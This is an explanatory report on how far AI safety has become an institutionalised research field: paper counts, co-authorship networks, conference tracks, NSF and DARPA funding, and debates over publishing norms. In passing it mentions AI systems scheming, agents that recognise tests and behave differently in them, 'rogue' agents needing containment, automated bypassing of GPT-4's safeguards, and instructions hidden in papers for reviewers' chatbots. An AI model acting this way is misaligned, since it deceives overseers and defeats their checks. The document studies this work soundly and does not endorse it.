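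ETO also covers far more than the leading conferences. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 applied AI to medicine, about a tenth of English-language AI research. That implies a total of about 2 million articles, so the 56,000 safety articles are a little under 3 per cent. Safety papers therefore make up a much larger share of NeurIPS papers than of AI research as a whole.

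However, even ETO's broad definition leaves out some work on existential risk. It ordinarily excludes research agendas and is less likely to include public policy papers. *ARCHES*, a survey of research directions for keeping humanity safe from AI, would probably not count, while a method for removing gender bias from a hiring program would.

Comparisons between editions of ETO's data can mislead. The American share fell from 40 per cent to 30 and then to 21 across three editions that mostly cover the same years. The second fall can't be real. It implies that the number of American articles dropped from about 13,500 to 11,829 when ETO removed 2018 from the data and added 2024, yet ETO also reports that American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. ETO improved its records of authors' employers between the last two editions, which is the most likely explanation.

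Juric and colleagues counted papers in the broad field of AI safety from 1985 to 2019, before language models became dominant. They found a marked increase from 2015, driven mainly by research on interpretability and explainability. *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the papers, the most of any technical journal, and the most common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which are older AI techniques. Very few papers covered reward hacking or interruptibility, the study of machines that let people switch them off. Juric and colleagues warned that much interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets.

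### What the papers are about

The 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* dealt mostly with ordinary failures of existing systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected them from 2,666 papers found through searches and 117 more found by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept papers that gave a clear need for safe AI as a motive and were not tied to one narrow application, then sorted them into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data, as in the snow-and-fog benchmark. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as machines resisting correction, and included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

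Noise probably ranked first partly because "robust" was one of the search terms. When the same two researchers later added papers from safety laboratories, the most common subject became systems whose designers had specified or tested them badly. The review also stopped in November 2023, and about 85 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared in 2024 and 2025, so it is good evidence about the earlier literature but not about current work.

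The newer papers are mostly about language models, but few are explicitly about catastrophe. In Silva and Oduro's count, 72 per cent had one of three main subjects: interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about the subjects closest to public warnings of disaster:

- 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems
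- 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities
- 2 on control, which means preventing harm from a system that may be working against its owners
- 1 on biological risks

Research explicitly about the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case is a small part of what the conferences publish, but Silva and Oduro went too far in concluding that these risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed work. They gave each paper one main subject, so a paper on interpretability counts only as interpretability, even if it is meant to help catch a deceptive machine. They also left out workshops, preprints and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities would probably appear. In the LessWrong count, 101 of 2,328 papers, about 4 per cent, fell under the same four subjects. Some of the difference between the two counts comes from the extra year,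 and some probably comes from the classifiers.

Agent foundations, MIRI's speciality, fell from 18 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to less than 1 per cent in 2025, even though the number of papers on it rose slightly, from six to about eight. Its share fell because nearly every other area of safety research grew.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 6,442. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and linked co-authors. The network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection.

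Homophily, measured as the share of collaboration links that joined two authors from the same group, was 83.1 per cent. The published figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the groups. If authors had chosen partners without regard to group, about 51 of the 100 links would still have been within a group, so the separation is real but should be measured against that baseline.

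Two features of the method probably make the separation look larger than it is. First, Roytburg and Miller labeled each author using the same papers that create the links, so two people who wrote both their papers together will always have the same label, whatever they think of the other community. Second, just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) had used keywords from both lists. The published percentages are consistent with a calculation that used only two groups, safety and ethics, which would either leave these mixed authors out or assign them to one group.

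Roytburg and Miller tested how much the connection between the groups depends on a few people by removing the best-connected authors in batches and measuring the network again. Homophily rose from 83.1 per cent to 85.8 after they removed 100 authors, and to 90.7 after 400, which shows that well-connected authors connect the two groups more than others do.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of these chains. When Roytburg and Miller reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random within the same network, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent. A few well-connected people would therefore dominate the chains however the network was divided, and the split between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points.

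The share of these connections that ran through the top 1 per cent fell to zero once Roytburg and Miller had removed 100 authors, so they call the connections extremely fragile. But the share also fell to zero with random labels, so the collapse is a general effect of removing a network's hubs, not evidence of a special weakness between safety and ethics.

The divide looks smaller when measured by distance between authors. Within five links, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were connected within the same distance, so ethics researchers were even less connected to one another than to safety researchers. At seven links, the gap between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

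Roytburg and Miller also defined "safety" broadly. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers from the two collections, and only 27.3 per cent of those that Roytburg and Miller called safety met the narrower definition. Most of the rest were about reliability or general machine learning. The network therefore mainly separates ethics researchers from technical researchers of many kinds, and can't show how separate people worried about extinction are from people worried about discrimination.

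Safety and ethics papers differ in content at least as much as in authorship. In Silva and Oduro's count, 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro defined the classes in a way that puts most research on social bias under ethics, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, in any class. Only three of these described racial harm in the language of safety.

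In their 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs of convergence between safety and ethics papers. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the two sets of papers were each year. The similarity has been rising, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. Both groups now study poor benchmarks, missing explanations and the malicious use of AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Even if the convergence is real, it is compatible with Roytburg and Miller's result, because two groups can study the same problem without writing papers together.

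### Motive and quality

Much of the recent growth has come from outside the organisations that set out to build the field. In the LessWrong count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had links to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change the result. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary machine-learning researchers now treat safety problems as worth working on.

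Writing a safety paper does not show that a researcher worries about extinction. A researcher may study how to stop a chatbot from explaining bomb-making because a company wants a reliable product, because the problem is interesting, or because conferences now accept such papers, and the abstract may be the same in each case. *ARCHES* noted that researchers tend to stress the concrete uses of their work, so those who do worry about extinction can be just as hard to recognise. The people who made the LessWrong count wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because language models judged this badly and even human judges could contradict one another.

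Counts are also poor at measuring quality, since a breakthrough and a trivial variation each add one. Citations help a little. ETO found that the average safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. This shows that other researchers noticed the work, but they may have cited it to criticise it or because the subject was fashionable. ETO's definition of safety also includes fairness and explainability, and papers on those subjects may account for most of the difference.

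### Leech's hidden contribution

Researchers' motives are hard to see, and perhaps they should not matter. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020), then a doctoral student, argued that academics who never think about existential risk may still be helping to reduce it. He wanted to correct the claim that hardly anyone worked on the problem. He used the narrow sense of safety, which covers anything that helps people control a far more capable AI, but he judged research by its usefulness instead of its purpose.

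He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. The share of their work that is relevant is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, and CS is the share of that research which also makes present systems safer. S is the share of AI research aimed directly at making present systems safer. SL is the share of present-day safety research that will also help with far more capable systems.

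Suppose that C is 0.8, CS is 0.02, S is 0.05 and SL is 0.1. Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0016 + 0.005 = 0.0066.

With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 594 people working full time. Leech assumed that such accidental help is worth 80 per cent less than deliberate work, which reduces the total to about 119. A review of the deliberate research published in 2019 listed about 110 researchers. On these illustrative numbers, academia's accidental contribution would be about as large as the safety community's deliberate one.

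Counting papers can improve some of these inputs. ETO put safety at about 2 per cent of AI research, even with fairness and explainability included. If S is 0.02 instead of 0.05, the estimate falls from 594 to 324. SL multiplies the whole estimate, so halving it reduces 594 to 297, and setting it to 0.01 gives 59, or about 12 after the discount. Counting papers cannot determine SL, because it depends on which of today's methods will work on machines that nobody has built. Leech acknowledged that SL would be near zero if the problems of present and future systems turned out to be separate, and he had little confidence in any particular estimate.

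Commenters on the post mostly objected to this point. One thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people with other goals will rarely solve its central problems. He credited the deliberate safety community with about 70 per cent of the valuable work. With the numbers above, that share would require a discount of about 92 per cent instead of 80. Another commenter pointed out that nobody calls animal welfare well funded because universities have large zoology departments.

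Leech had also listed nine useful academic contributions, including adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples designed to fool it. The first commenter noted that these nine had taken about two decades, while Leech had named two results from the safety community in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that he had listed only the contributions he had happened across.

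## Conferences, journals, grants and university posts

Leech argued that academics may help AI safety without intending to. Conference tracks, grant programmes and professorships, however, show what learned societies, universities and funders have deliberately chosen to support. Most of these tracks, programmes and posts serve AI safety in the broad sense, and several also include research on existential risk, usually under another name.

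### From a workshop to a track

A workshop is the easiest venue to set up. The conference provides a room for a day, and volunteers invite and select papers. MIRI's *Corrigibility* appeared at an AAAI workshop in 2015. Researchers started workshops named for AI safety at AAAI and IJCAI in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted one on machine learning safety in 2022. Workshop organisers usually have to submit a new proposal each year, so a workshop is good evidence that some researchers wanted to meet, but only weak evidence of what the conference's organisers think of the subject.

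AAAI's autumn symposia are similar. *The 3rd Symposium on AI Trustworthiness and Risk Assessment for Challenged Contexts*, planned for November 2026, invites papers on standards, risk classification and measuring uncertainty, which are all safety topics in the broad sense.

A track counts for more because it belongs to the main conference and has its own chairs and criteria and a place in the proceedings. AAAI ran a track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on AI alignment at its Philadelphia conference in early 2025. The Philadelphia alignment papers fill a 586-page issue of the proceedings, published that April (AAAI, 2025). The alignment volume from the next conference, held in Singapore in January 2026, is at least 50% longer and lists at least 97 papers (AAAI, 2026).

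The alignment track is still small for AAAI. The main track of the Singapore conference received nearly 29,000 papers, according to AAAI, and roughly 23,000 remained after compliance checks. Even if the main track had accepted only one in ten of those, it would have been more than twenty times the size of the alignment track.

The third alignment track will meet in Montréal in February 2027. Its call for papers lists "Corrigibility and Controllability" and "Recursive Self-Improvement" among its keywords (AAAI, 2026). The first comes from MIRI's work on the shutdown problem. The second is the process behind Good's intelligence explosion, which an AAAI panel doubted in 2009. One of the track's two chairs is Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who led *The Off-Switch Game* as a doctoral student.

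AAAI asks referees for the track to judge whether a paper places itself within "the field of AI Alignment" and engages with earlier approaches, so it treats alignment as a field with a literature that newcomers should know. In its calls for both the 2025 and 2026 conferences, AAAI also said that it wants these questions to stand "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research", which suggests that most of its members do not yet rank the two equally.

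The published papers cover a much wider range of topics than the call suggests. The 2026 volume includes a test of how well language models write Chinese essays, a method for improving colour perception, a measure of how realistic three-dimensional shapes look, and attacks on programs that predict share prices. "Alignment" can mean matching almost any output to human judgement, so the track attracts work that has little to do with controlling powerful machines.

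Judging by their titles, about ten of the 97 papers address problems that people worried about extinction would recognise as their own. One tests how well language models deceive one another. Two by Gabriel Recchia and co-authors are on scalable oversight, the problem an owner faces when she can't check everything her cleaning robot does. One of these provides a collection of arguments with the errors marked, for testing oversight methods, and the other studies how confirmation bias interferes with oversight. Titles are only a rough guide, though, and some of the many papers on tricking chatbots into misbehaving may also matter for stronger systems.

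### Conferences and journals of its own

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second a year later. The second has formal proceedings, copyrighted by AAAI, which run to at least 650 pages and include the co-authorship study by Roytburg and Miller. The association covers safety and ethics together by design, so it isn't evidence that safety has become a separate field.

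Few conferences specialise in AI safety or ethics. Of the twelve that Roytburg and Miller chose, three do, and none of these is mainly for existential risk. AIES and FAccT are mainly for ethics, and SaTML is for the security and trustworthiness of machine learning.

AI ethics reached this stage earlier. AIES began in 2018 as a small meeting held alongside AAAI, with 57 papers. For its 2025 conference, it sent out 748 papers for review and accepted 238, or 32 per cent, and it describes itself as fully independent (AIES, 2025). The alignment track could develop in the same way. But a venue can grow without its subject taking up a larger share of research. Silva and Oduro found that ethics kept roughly the same share of conference papers from 2020 to 2025.

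ETO found no authoritative journal of AI safety. This matters less than it would in medicine, because AI researchers have long published their best work at conferences. Most of them also use the preprint server arXiv, which divides computer science into about forty classes, including robotics, cryptography, and computers and society. It has no class for AI safety, so researchers file their safety papers under machine learning, AI or another class.

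### Twenty million dollars from the National Science Foundation

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals with a budget of $20 million over two years. The NSF planned to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four years.

NSF's requirements for applicants were close to those of safety engineering. Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, propose a way to measure how safe the system was, and test that method. NSF said it would return proposals for larger projects unread if they did not include an experiment on a real learning system. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer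 only by making it more accurate.

The call still allowed for work on the problems behind the narrow sense of AI safety. Its list of undesirable behaviour includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes both Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's paperclip machine. The call also mentions reverse-engineering a trained model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

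Few of the winners took that up. NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects, most of them on self-driving cars, robots, power grids and similar systems. A team in Virginia set out to create rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, and then to correct the software. Only two projects were clearly about systems that generate text. One of these, at Harvard, was the only one of the eleven whose title referred to the long term.

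The programme funded at least one project in a second round, judging by a list on CPS-VO, a website for researchers who connect computers to physical machinery. The list includes an award to George Mason University, again for work on self-driving cars, with the programme's initials in its title and an award number that appears to date from 2024. NSF has since marked the programme as archived. It had promised only two years of funding, so the programme expired rather than being cancelled, but a field with secure public support would expect another call for proposals.

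A quarter of the programme's money came from a private funder, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of 5 million dollars to NSF and classed it under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF discussed health care, commerce and transport. The two could fund the same programme without agreeing on what they meant by safety. NSF barred Open Philanthropy's employees from taking part in any proposal.

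The programme may count as public recognition, since NSF provided most of the money and applied its own review criteria, which a private foundation can't arrange by itself. But nobody knows whether NSF would have run the programme without the donation.

### National security and loss of control

The newest American programme is AI Forge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs jointly with NSF, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works on AI tests and standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university applicants, sets challenges in three areas: interpretability, AI control, and robustness to attack. DARPA drew the challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

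Several of the challenges read like the literature on existential risk with the extinction taken out:

- One asks for a secure enclosure for AI agents, designed on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy because its learned goals differ from its operator's. DARPA gives the example of an automated scientist that "exhibits rogue behavior".
- Another asks for models that notice when they are unsure and stop to ask a person if the stakes are high. The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* defers to its owner for the same reason.
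- A third asks for tests whose results predict how an agent will behave in use, because capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

In 2016 GCRI, a very small think tank, included containment as one of six conditions in its fault tree. A decade later the US government wants universities to work on containment, officially for military purposes. NSF expects the research to speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, which some people who worry about extinction would consider part of the danger. Researchers who accept the funding could therefore help to control AI systems while also helping to put them in charge of more things.

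In late August 2026 the programme had 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the programme's online portal. The first round had closed, and GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* said a schedule for the next would follow. Joining requires little of a university and commits it to nothing, so the figure of 129 measures interest. That interest is still more official than the 300 applications of 2015, because each university was asked for a single response approved by its provost, its vice president for research or someone of equal rank, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice posted on LessWrong.

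Britain has used public money more directly for alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Contributing partners include a Canadian public research body, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, had earlier committed £59 million to a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, whose 2024 paper described AI safety as a problem of human survival.

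### What private donors pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than 205 million dollars since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the outlet should know the figure but is not an independent source. That is about 100 million dollars a year, or ten times what NSF's safety programme spent in each of its two years.

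The two sums cover different things. Coefficient's total includes non-profits, individual researchers and policy groups as well as universities, while NSF also funds relevant research through its ordinary programmes. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 forum post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, complained that people worried about existential risk tend to overlook this kind of funding. The commenter wrote that public money had long supported safety research, but through places like York's laboratory for safe autonomous systems and DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Donors provide a much larger share of the funding for AI safety in the narrow sense than in the broad sense.

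The same commenter predicted that new academic funding would go to making present systems obey their makers, to responsible use, and to traditional hazard analysis. The commenter thought work on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans probably would not get funding, because nobody could publish enough on it in the usual venues to fill a dissertation. NSF's eleven projects fit the prediction very well. The calls for the AAAI tracks and AI Forge fit it less well, though the commenter had allowed that new tracks might change the situation.

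### Professors, courses and a summer's training

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that alignment seemed "very fringe" to most academics until quite recently. Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES* in 2020, is now a professor, as are Hadfield-Menell and Mitchell Gordon, the other chair of the AAAI track. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard who is about to become a professor at Boston University, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says there is no shortage of students.

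These careers show that computer science departments will hire people who work on safety, but not that they have created posts for it. A professor who studies interpretability today can study something else in five years, and when she retires the department can replace her with a database specialist. Centres are somewhat more permanent. Russell's at Berkeley has lasted ten years, but it began with a donor's money.

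Degree courses have changed less than research. The computer science curriculum guidelines that ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and AAAI jointly issued in 2023 include a unit on the applications and social impact of AI, but none called AI safety. A student can study fairness, privacy and human oversight in a degree that follows the guidelines without hearing of corrigibility. Lecturers can teach more than the guidelines require. In 2023 the Amsterdam student reported that one member of his faculty wanted to design a course covering scalable oversight, and that four others were beginning to read about existential safety with an open mind.

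Organisations outside universities have filled much of the gap. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, runs workshops, competitions and fellowships and offers an introductory course with Coursera. The best-known programme is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors for a few months. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. It now rejects nearly as large a share of its applicants as Harvard does.

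The rise in applications shows that many people want a quicker way into the subject than a doctorate, but it doesn't measure growth in trained researchers, because the number of places grows far more slowly. Stephen McAleese, who keeps a running count of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. He counted staff at organisations known for such work, so he probably missed many academics who study robustness or fairness in ordinary departments. His figure is closer to a count of the field in the narrow sense than in the broad one. Even so, it is far smaller than Leech's estimate of at least 84,000 academic computer scientists working on AI.

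### Why the work moves to companies

The Amsterdam student expected the academic share of safety research to grow faster than the companies' share, because most researchers and most conventional funding are in universities. Academic interest did increase, but according to Transformer, AI companies and well-funded non-profits do a growing share of the research, mainly because of computing power, access and pay.

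Less than a decade ago, a researcher could train a language model on a few GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Training one of the best models in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. If such a run lasts three months, a university laboratory with 100 of the same chips would need 250 years. The entire budget of NSF's two-year programme would pay for at most a tenth of one run.

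Most safety research does not involve training a model of that size. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested existing networks, and an experiment on reward hacking can run on an ordinary computer. Large models are needed when the question is about scale, for example whether a training method that makes a small model honest still works on a much larger one.

The companies also keep their best models closed, so outsiders can type in questions and read the answers, but can't look inside the network or change how it was trained. They can measure how often a model lies, for example, but can't find which part of the network is responsible. Many researchers download other models, which are published with all their internal numbers, but then have to argue that their findings also hold for the closed ones.

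Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Some company employees report having hardly more access than academics. The belief can still draw researchers to companies, because research on an older model feels less relevant. Pay can also draw them, as the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

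DARPA argues that companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff, and that research needing both massive scale and "deep, mission-driven work" is difficult to pursue in a university or a company alone. AI Forge is meant to solve this by giving university teams the companies' models and computing power. On a smaller scale, the Center for AI Safety already lends out a computer cluster, whose users include professors at Stanford, Maryland and Tübingen. One project that used the cluster found a way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models automatically, so academics with modest resources can still make discoveries that matter to the companies.

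The movement of safety researchers to companies makes it harder to judge how much recognition the field has gained. A company that hires a hundred of them clearly considers the work worth paying for, without any donor having to persuade it. But it can close the team whenever its priorities change, and it controls what the researchers publish. A tenured professor has a smaller budget but is much harder to redirect.

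### Does a field that donors built count as recognised?

A sceptic could argue that the institutions of existential safety are evidence only that a few rich people believe in it. Donors started Russell's centre, paid for a quarter of NSF's programme, and pay for most of the training. Some academics will apply for funding if enough is offered, whatever they think of the cause.

The usual reply to concerns about AI safety's private funding is that other sciences also began with private money, and it hasn't hurt their reputations. The Rockefeller Foundation funded much of early molecular biology in the 1930s, and the Daniel Guggenheim Fund paid American universities to set up schools of aeronautical engineering between 1926 and 1930.

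The reply is correct but weaker than it seems, because parapsychology also had private donors. When the Guggenheim Fund closed in 1930 as planned, the universities kept the schools it had funded. But when the founder of Duke's parapsychology laboratory retired in 1965, the university gave up the laboratory, which continued elsewhere with private money. Starting with private donations therefore doesn't count for or against a field, but whether others later take over the funding does.

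In late 2026, AI safety's institutions vary in how much they depend on donors. AAAI's track and the professors' posts would very probably survive if the donors lost interest. AI Forge depends on the government and the companies. MATS and many of the non-profits would shrink or close unless companies or governments stepped in. The closest thing to a real test was NSF's first programme, which NSF let lapse after two years, although the agency is now a partner in AI Forge.

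Public posts are uncertain evidence of outside acceptance, because some of the people who now hold them came from donor-funded institutions. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and was head of safety at CAISI by late 2025, according to Transformer. His appointment could mean that the government has accepted the community's expertise, or that part of the community has moved into government and approves of its own work there. AI Forge's challenges are better evidence because they came from a wider group.

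The table shows the state of each institutional marker in October 2026. "Partial" means that an institution accepts the work but was not set up for it, or that it exists but is new, small or dependent on donors.

| Marker | AI safety (broad sense) | AI existential safety (narrow sense) |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops at general AI conferences | Present since 2019 | Partial: the workshops accept such papers |
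| Track at a main conference | Present at AAAI | Partial: named in AAAI's call, about a tenth of the 2026 titles |
| Conference of its own | Partial: IASEAI, shared with ethics | Absent |
| Authoritative journal | Absent | Absent |
| Class of its own on arXiv | Absent | Absent |
| Public funding | Present: NSF's ended programme, AI Forge, British programmes | Partial: money for alignment and control, often justified in other terms |
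| University posts | Present | Partial: individual professors and a few centres |
| Place in curriculum guidelines | Partial: a unit on social impact | Absent |
| Training outside universities | Present | Present, mostly paid for by donors |

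## Peer review, secrecy and the testing of claims

Most sciences rely on peer review, open publication and replication to tell sound results from unsound ones. Conference tracks, grants and professorships are not evidence that a field's researchers can do this. Many people who work on AI safety in the narrow sense find these methods too slow for the danger they expect, and some think that publishing can add to it. Studies of how AI safety researchers review and publish their work are mostly about this group, while safety benchmarks cover harms of every kind.

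### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton argued that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into one epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. According to the summary published by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

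The team started in 2022 from the grants of the FTX Future Fund, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview. The fund gave away the money of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, until his company went bankrupt that November. The team then examined four channels through which the community's ideas develop and spread:

1. **Online communities.** People meet on web forums and get career advice from 80,000 Hours, a website that ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglect and lists jobs in each.
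2. **Forecasting.** Members publish estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
3. **Papers.** Researchers post work on the forums without peer review, and others build on it very quickly.
4. **Prize competitions.** In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that would change its own estimates of the risk from AI.

Ahmed told Overthink that the community defines safety so vaguely that it can hardly point to a measurement showing that any system has become safer. Engineers test an aeroplane in the conditions it will fly in, but she found much of this work abstract and detached from any setting. She also thought the community had ruled out some solutions in advance, such as not using AI for a task at all, and she wanted its leading figures to say what society would lose if they were wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment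 Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, draws on the study's further warnings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture in which everybody makes the same mistake.

Describing how beliefs spread cannot show that they are false. Medical students also learn from a few textbooks and find jobs through people they know. The study is more useful as a guide to where errors could go unnoticed, such as in forum papers that nobody outside the circle reads. It is also limited because it starts from the grants of an effective altruist, which naturally lead to other effective altruists. Most of the safety papers at recent machine-learning conferences have no known link to the movement's organisations.

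The prize does not fit the charge of monoculture well, because the fund was offering outsiders money to argue that it was wrong. But the fund also set the question and would have picked the winners.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argued that the community is not insular because it has members in many countries and disciplines, including people who build AI and would lose money from strict regulation. However, he defined membership by shared concern about AI, so any biologist or law professor who is worried about AI counts, and a group defined that way is bound to be diverse. The smaller group of people who post on the same forums and live in the same two or three cities can still be insular.

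### Three months is a long time

The usual defence of forums and preprints is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that AI changes as much in that time as other subjects do in three years. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described colleagues who expect human-level AI within two years and feel they cannot spend time writing.

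Machine-learning researchers in general also rely on preprints, and most people have seen the important papers on social media before a conference begins. So a safety researcher who posts a preprint is following normal practice in computer science, though posting only on a forum is less usual.

Peer review in machine learning is also not very reliable. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. Each committee accepted only between a fifth and a quarter of the papers, so more than half of the papers one committee accepted were rejected by the other. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been nearly 80 per cent. Review did identify some good work, but a rejection was weak evidence of a paper's quality. Conditions have probably become worse since. ICML has condemned referees who use chatbots to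 read papers for them, and authors who hide instructions to those chatbots in their papers.

Transformer found detailed, fast and good-faith exchanges, rare in traditional venues, on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. But to join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Journal editors, by contrast, will consider a paper from a stranger. Vetting writers instead of individual papers is quicker, but it lets the forum's members decide whose criticism they will hear.

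LessWrong also puts off some of the outsiders who could find mistakes. The site carries posts on subjects such as transhumanism, and its writers have at times treated unproven claims as settled, for example that AI systems will be rational agents. According to David Krueger, some established academics conclude that its users are very confident despite knowing very little.

### Krueger's three reasons

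Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recounted what safety researchers outside universities told him when he urged them to publish at machine-learning conferences. They gave three reasons for not doing so:

1. Everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
2. They did not know how to write machine-learning papers.
3. They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger answered that people the researchers had never met might have the expertise they needed, and that the researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone who knew how. He concluded that their incentives were wrong and that funders should pay only for work that outsiders can read. He added, as a cynical thought, that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers have to come and ask, and no stronger competitor makes the work obsolete.

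His post recalls a few conversations in stylised form, so it cannot show how common these reasons were. The moat argument is its weakest part. Commenters pointed out that anyone can read a forum post without paying, and that people who find formatting and refereeing tedious don't need a hidden motive to avoid them.

The best reply came from a researcher who works on alignment through neuroscience. He guessed that writing for conferences would halve the amount of real research done on some projects, and do more harm if it changed which projects people chose. He also thought he had reached far more neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations than journals would have. He might be right about himself, but another commenter called him unusually proactive and noted that he had a doctorate, which many others in the community did not. Young researchers without one have little besides published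 papers to show people who don't know them.

The benefits of publishing also go mostly to other people. Suppose a paper takes its author two months to write, saves her no time, and saves ten strangers one month each. Writing it is not worth her time, although the field gains eight months. The commenter who made this general argument, and who writes for both journals and forums, said that his thinking has to be clearer for reviewed work. He thought referees would quickly reject much forum research because it repeats work its authors had never heard of. Transformer reported the same complaint from specialists in language processing, who say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of neural networks, keep rediscovering known methods because they ignore academic venues.

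Preprints are a partial compromise. One commenter turned two pieces of forum work into preprints and thought it clearly worthwhile, though both needed heavy rewriting. The preprints brought the work to more readers but were not peer reviewed.

### Chimpanzees and scheming

In the 1960s and 1970s, several American psychologists taught sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and enthusiasts took this for an invented word, though she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, was making sentences. In 1979, after reviewing the videotapes, he reported that Nim usually signed because a teacher had just prompted him, often with the same signs, and that his longer strings of signs were mostly repetition.

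Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared this episode with current AI research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). Their subject was scheming, meaning that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend. They found similar faults in both literatures:

- Researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes.
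- Many studies lacked a clear hypothesis or a control condition, so a reader could not tell what the result ruled out.
- The theory was weak, without an agreed account of what would count as scheming.
- Writers described behaviour in words for human states of mind, such as "pretending", that the evidence did not justify.

They also warned of groupthink. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they observed that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that superintelligence might be near. They wanted better experiments on scheming because the risk might be serious.

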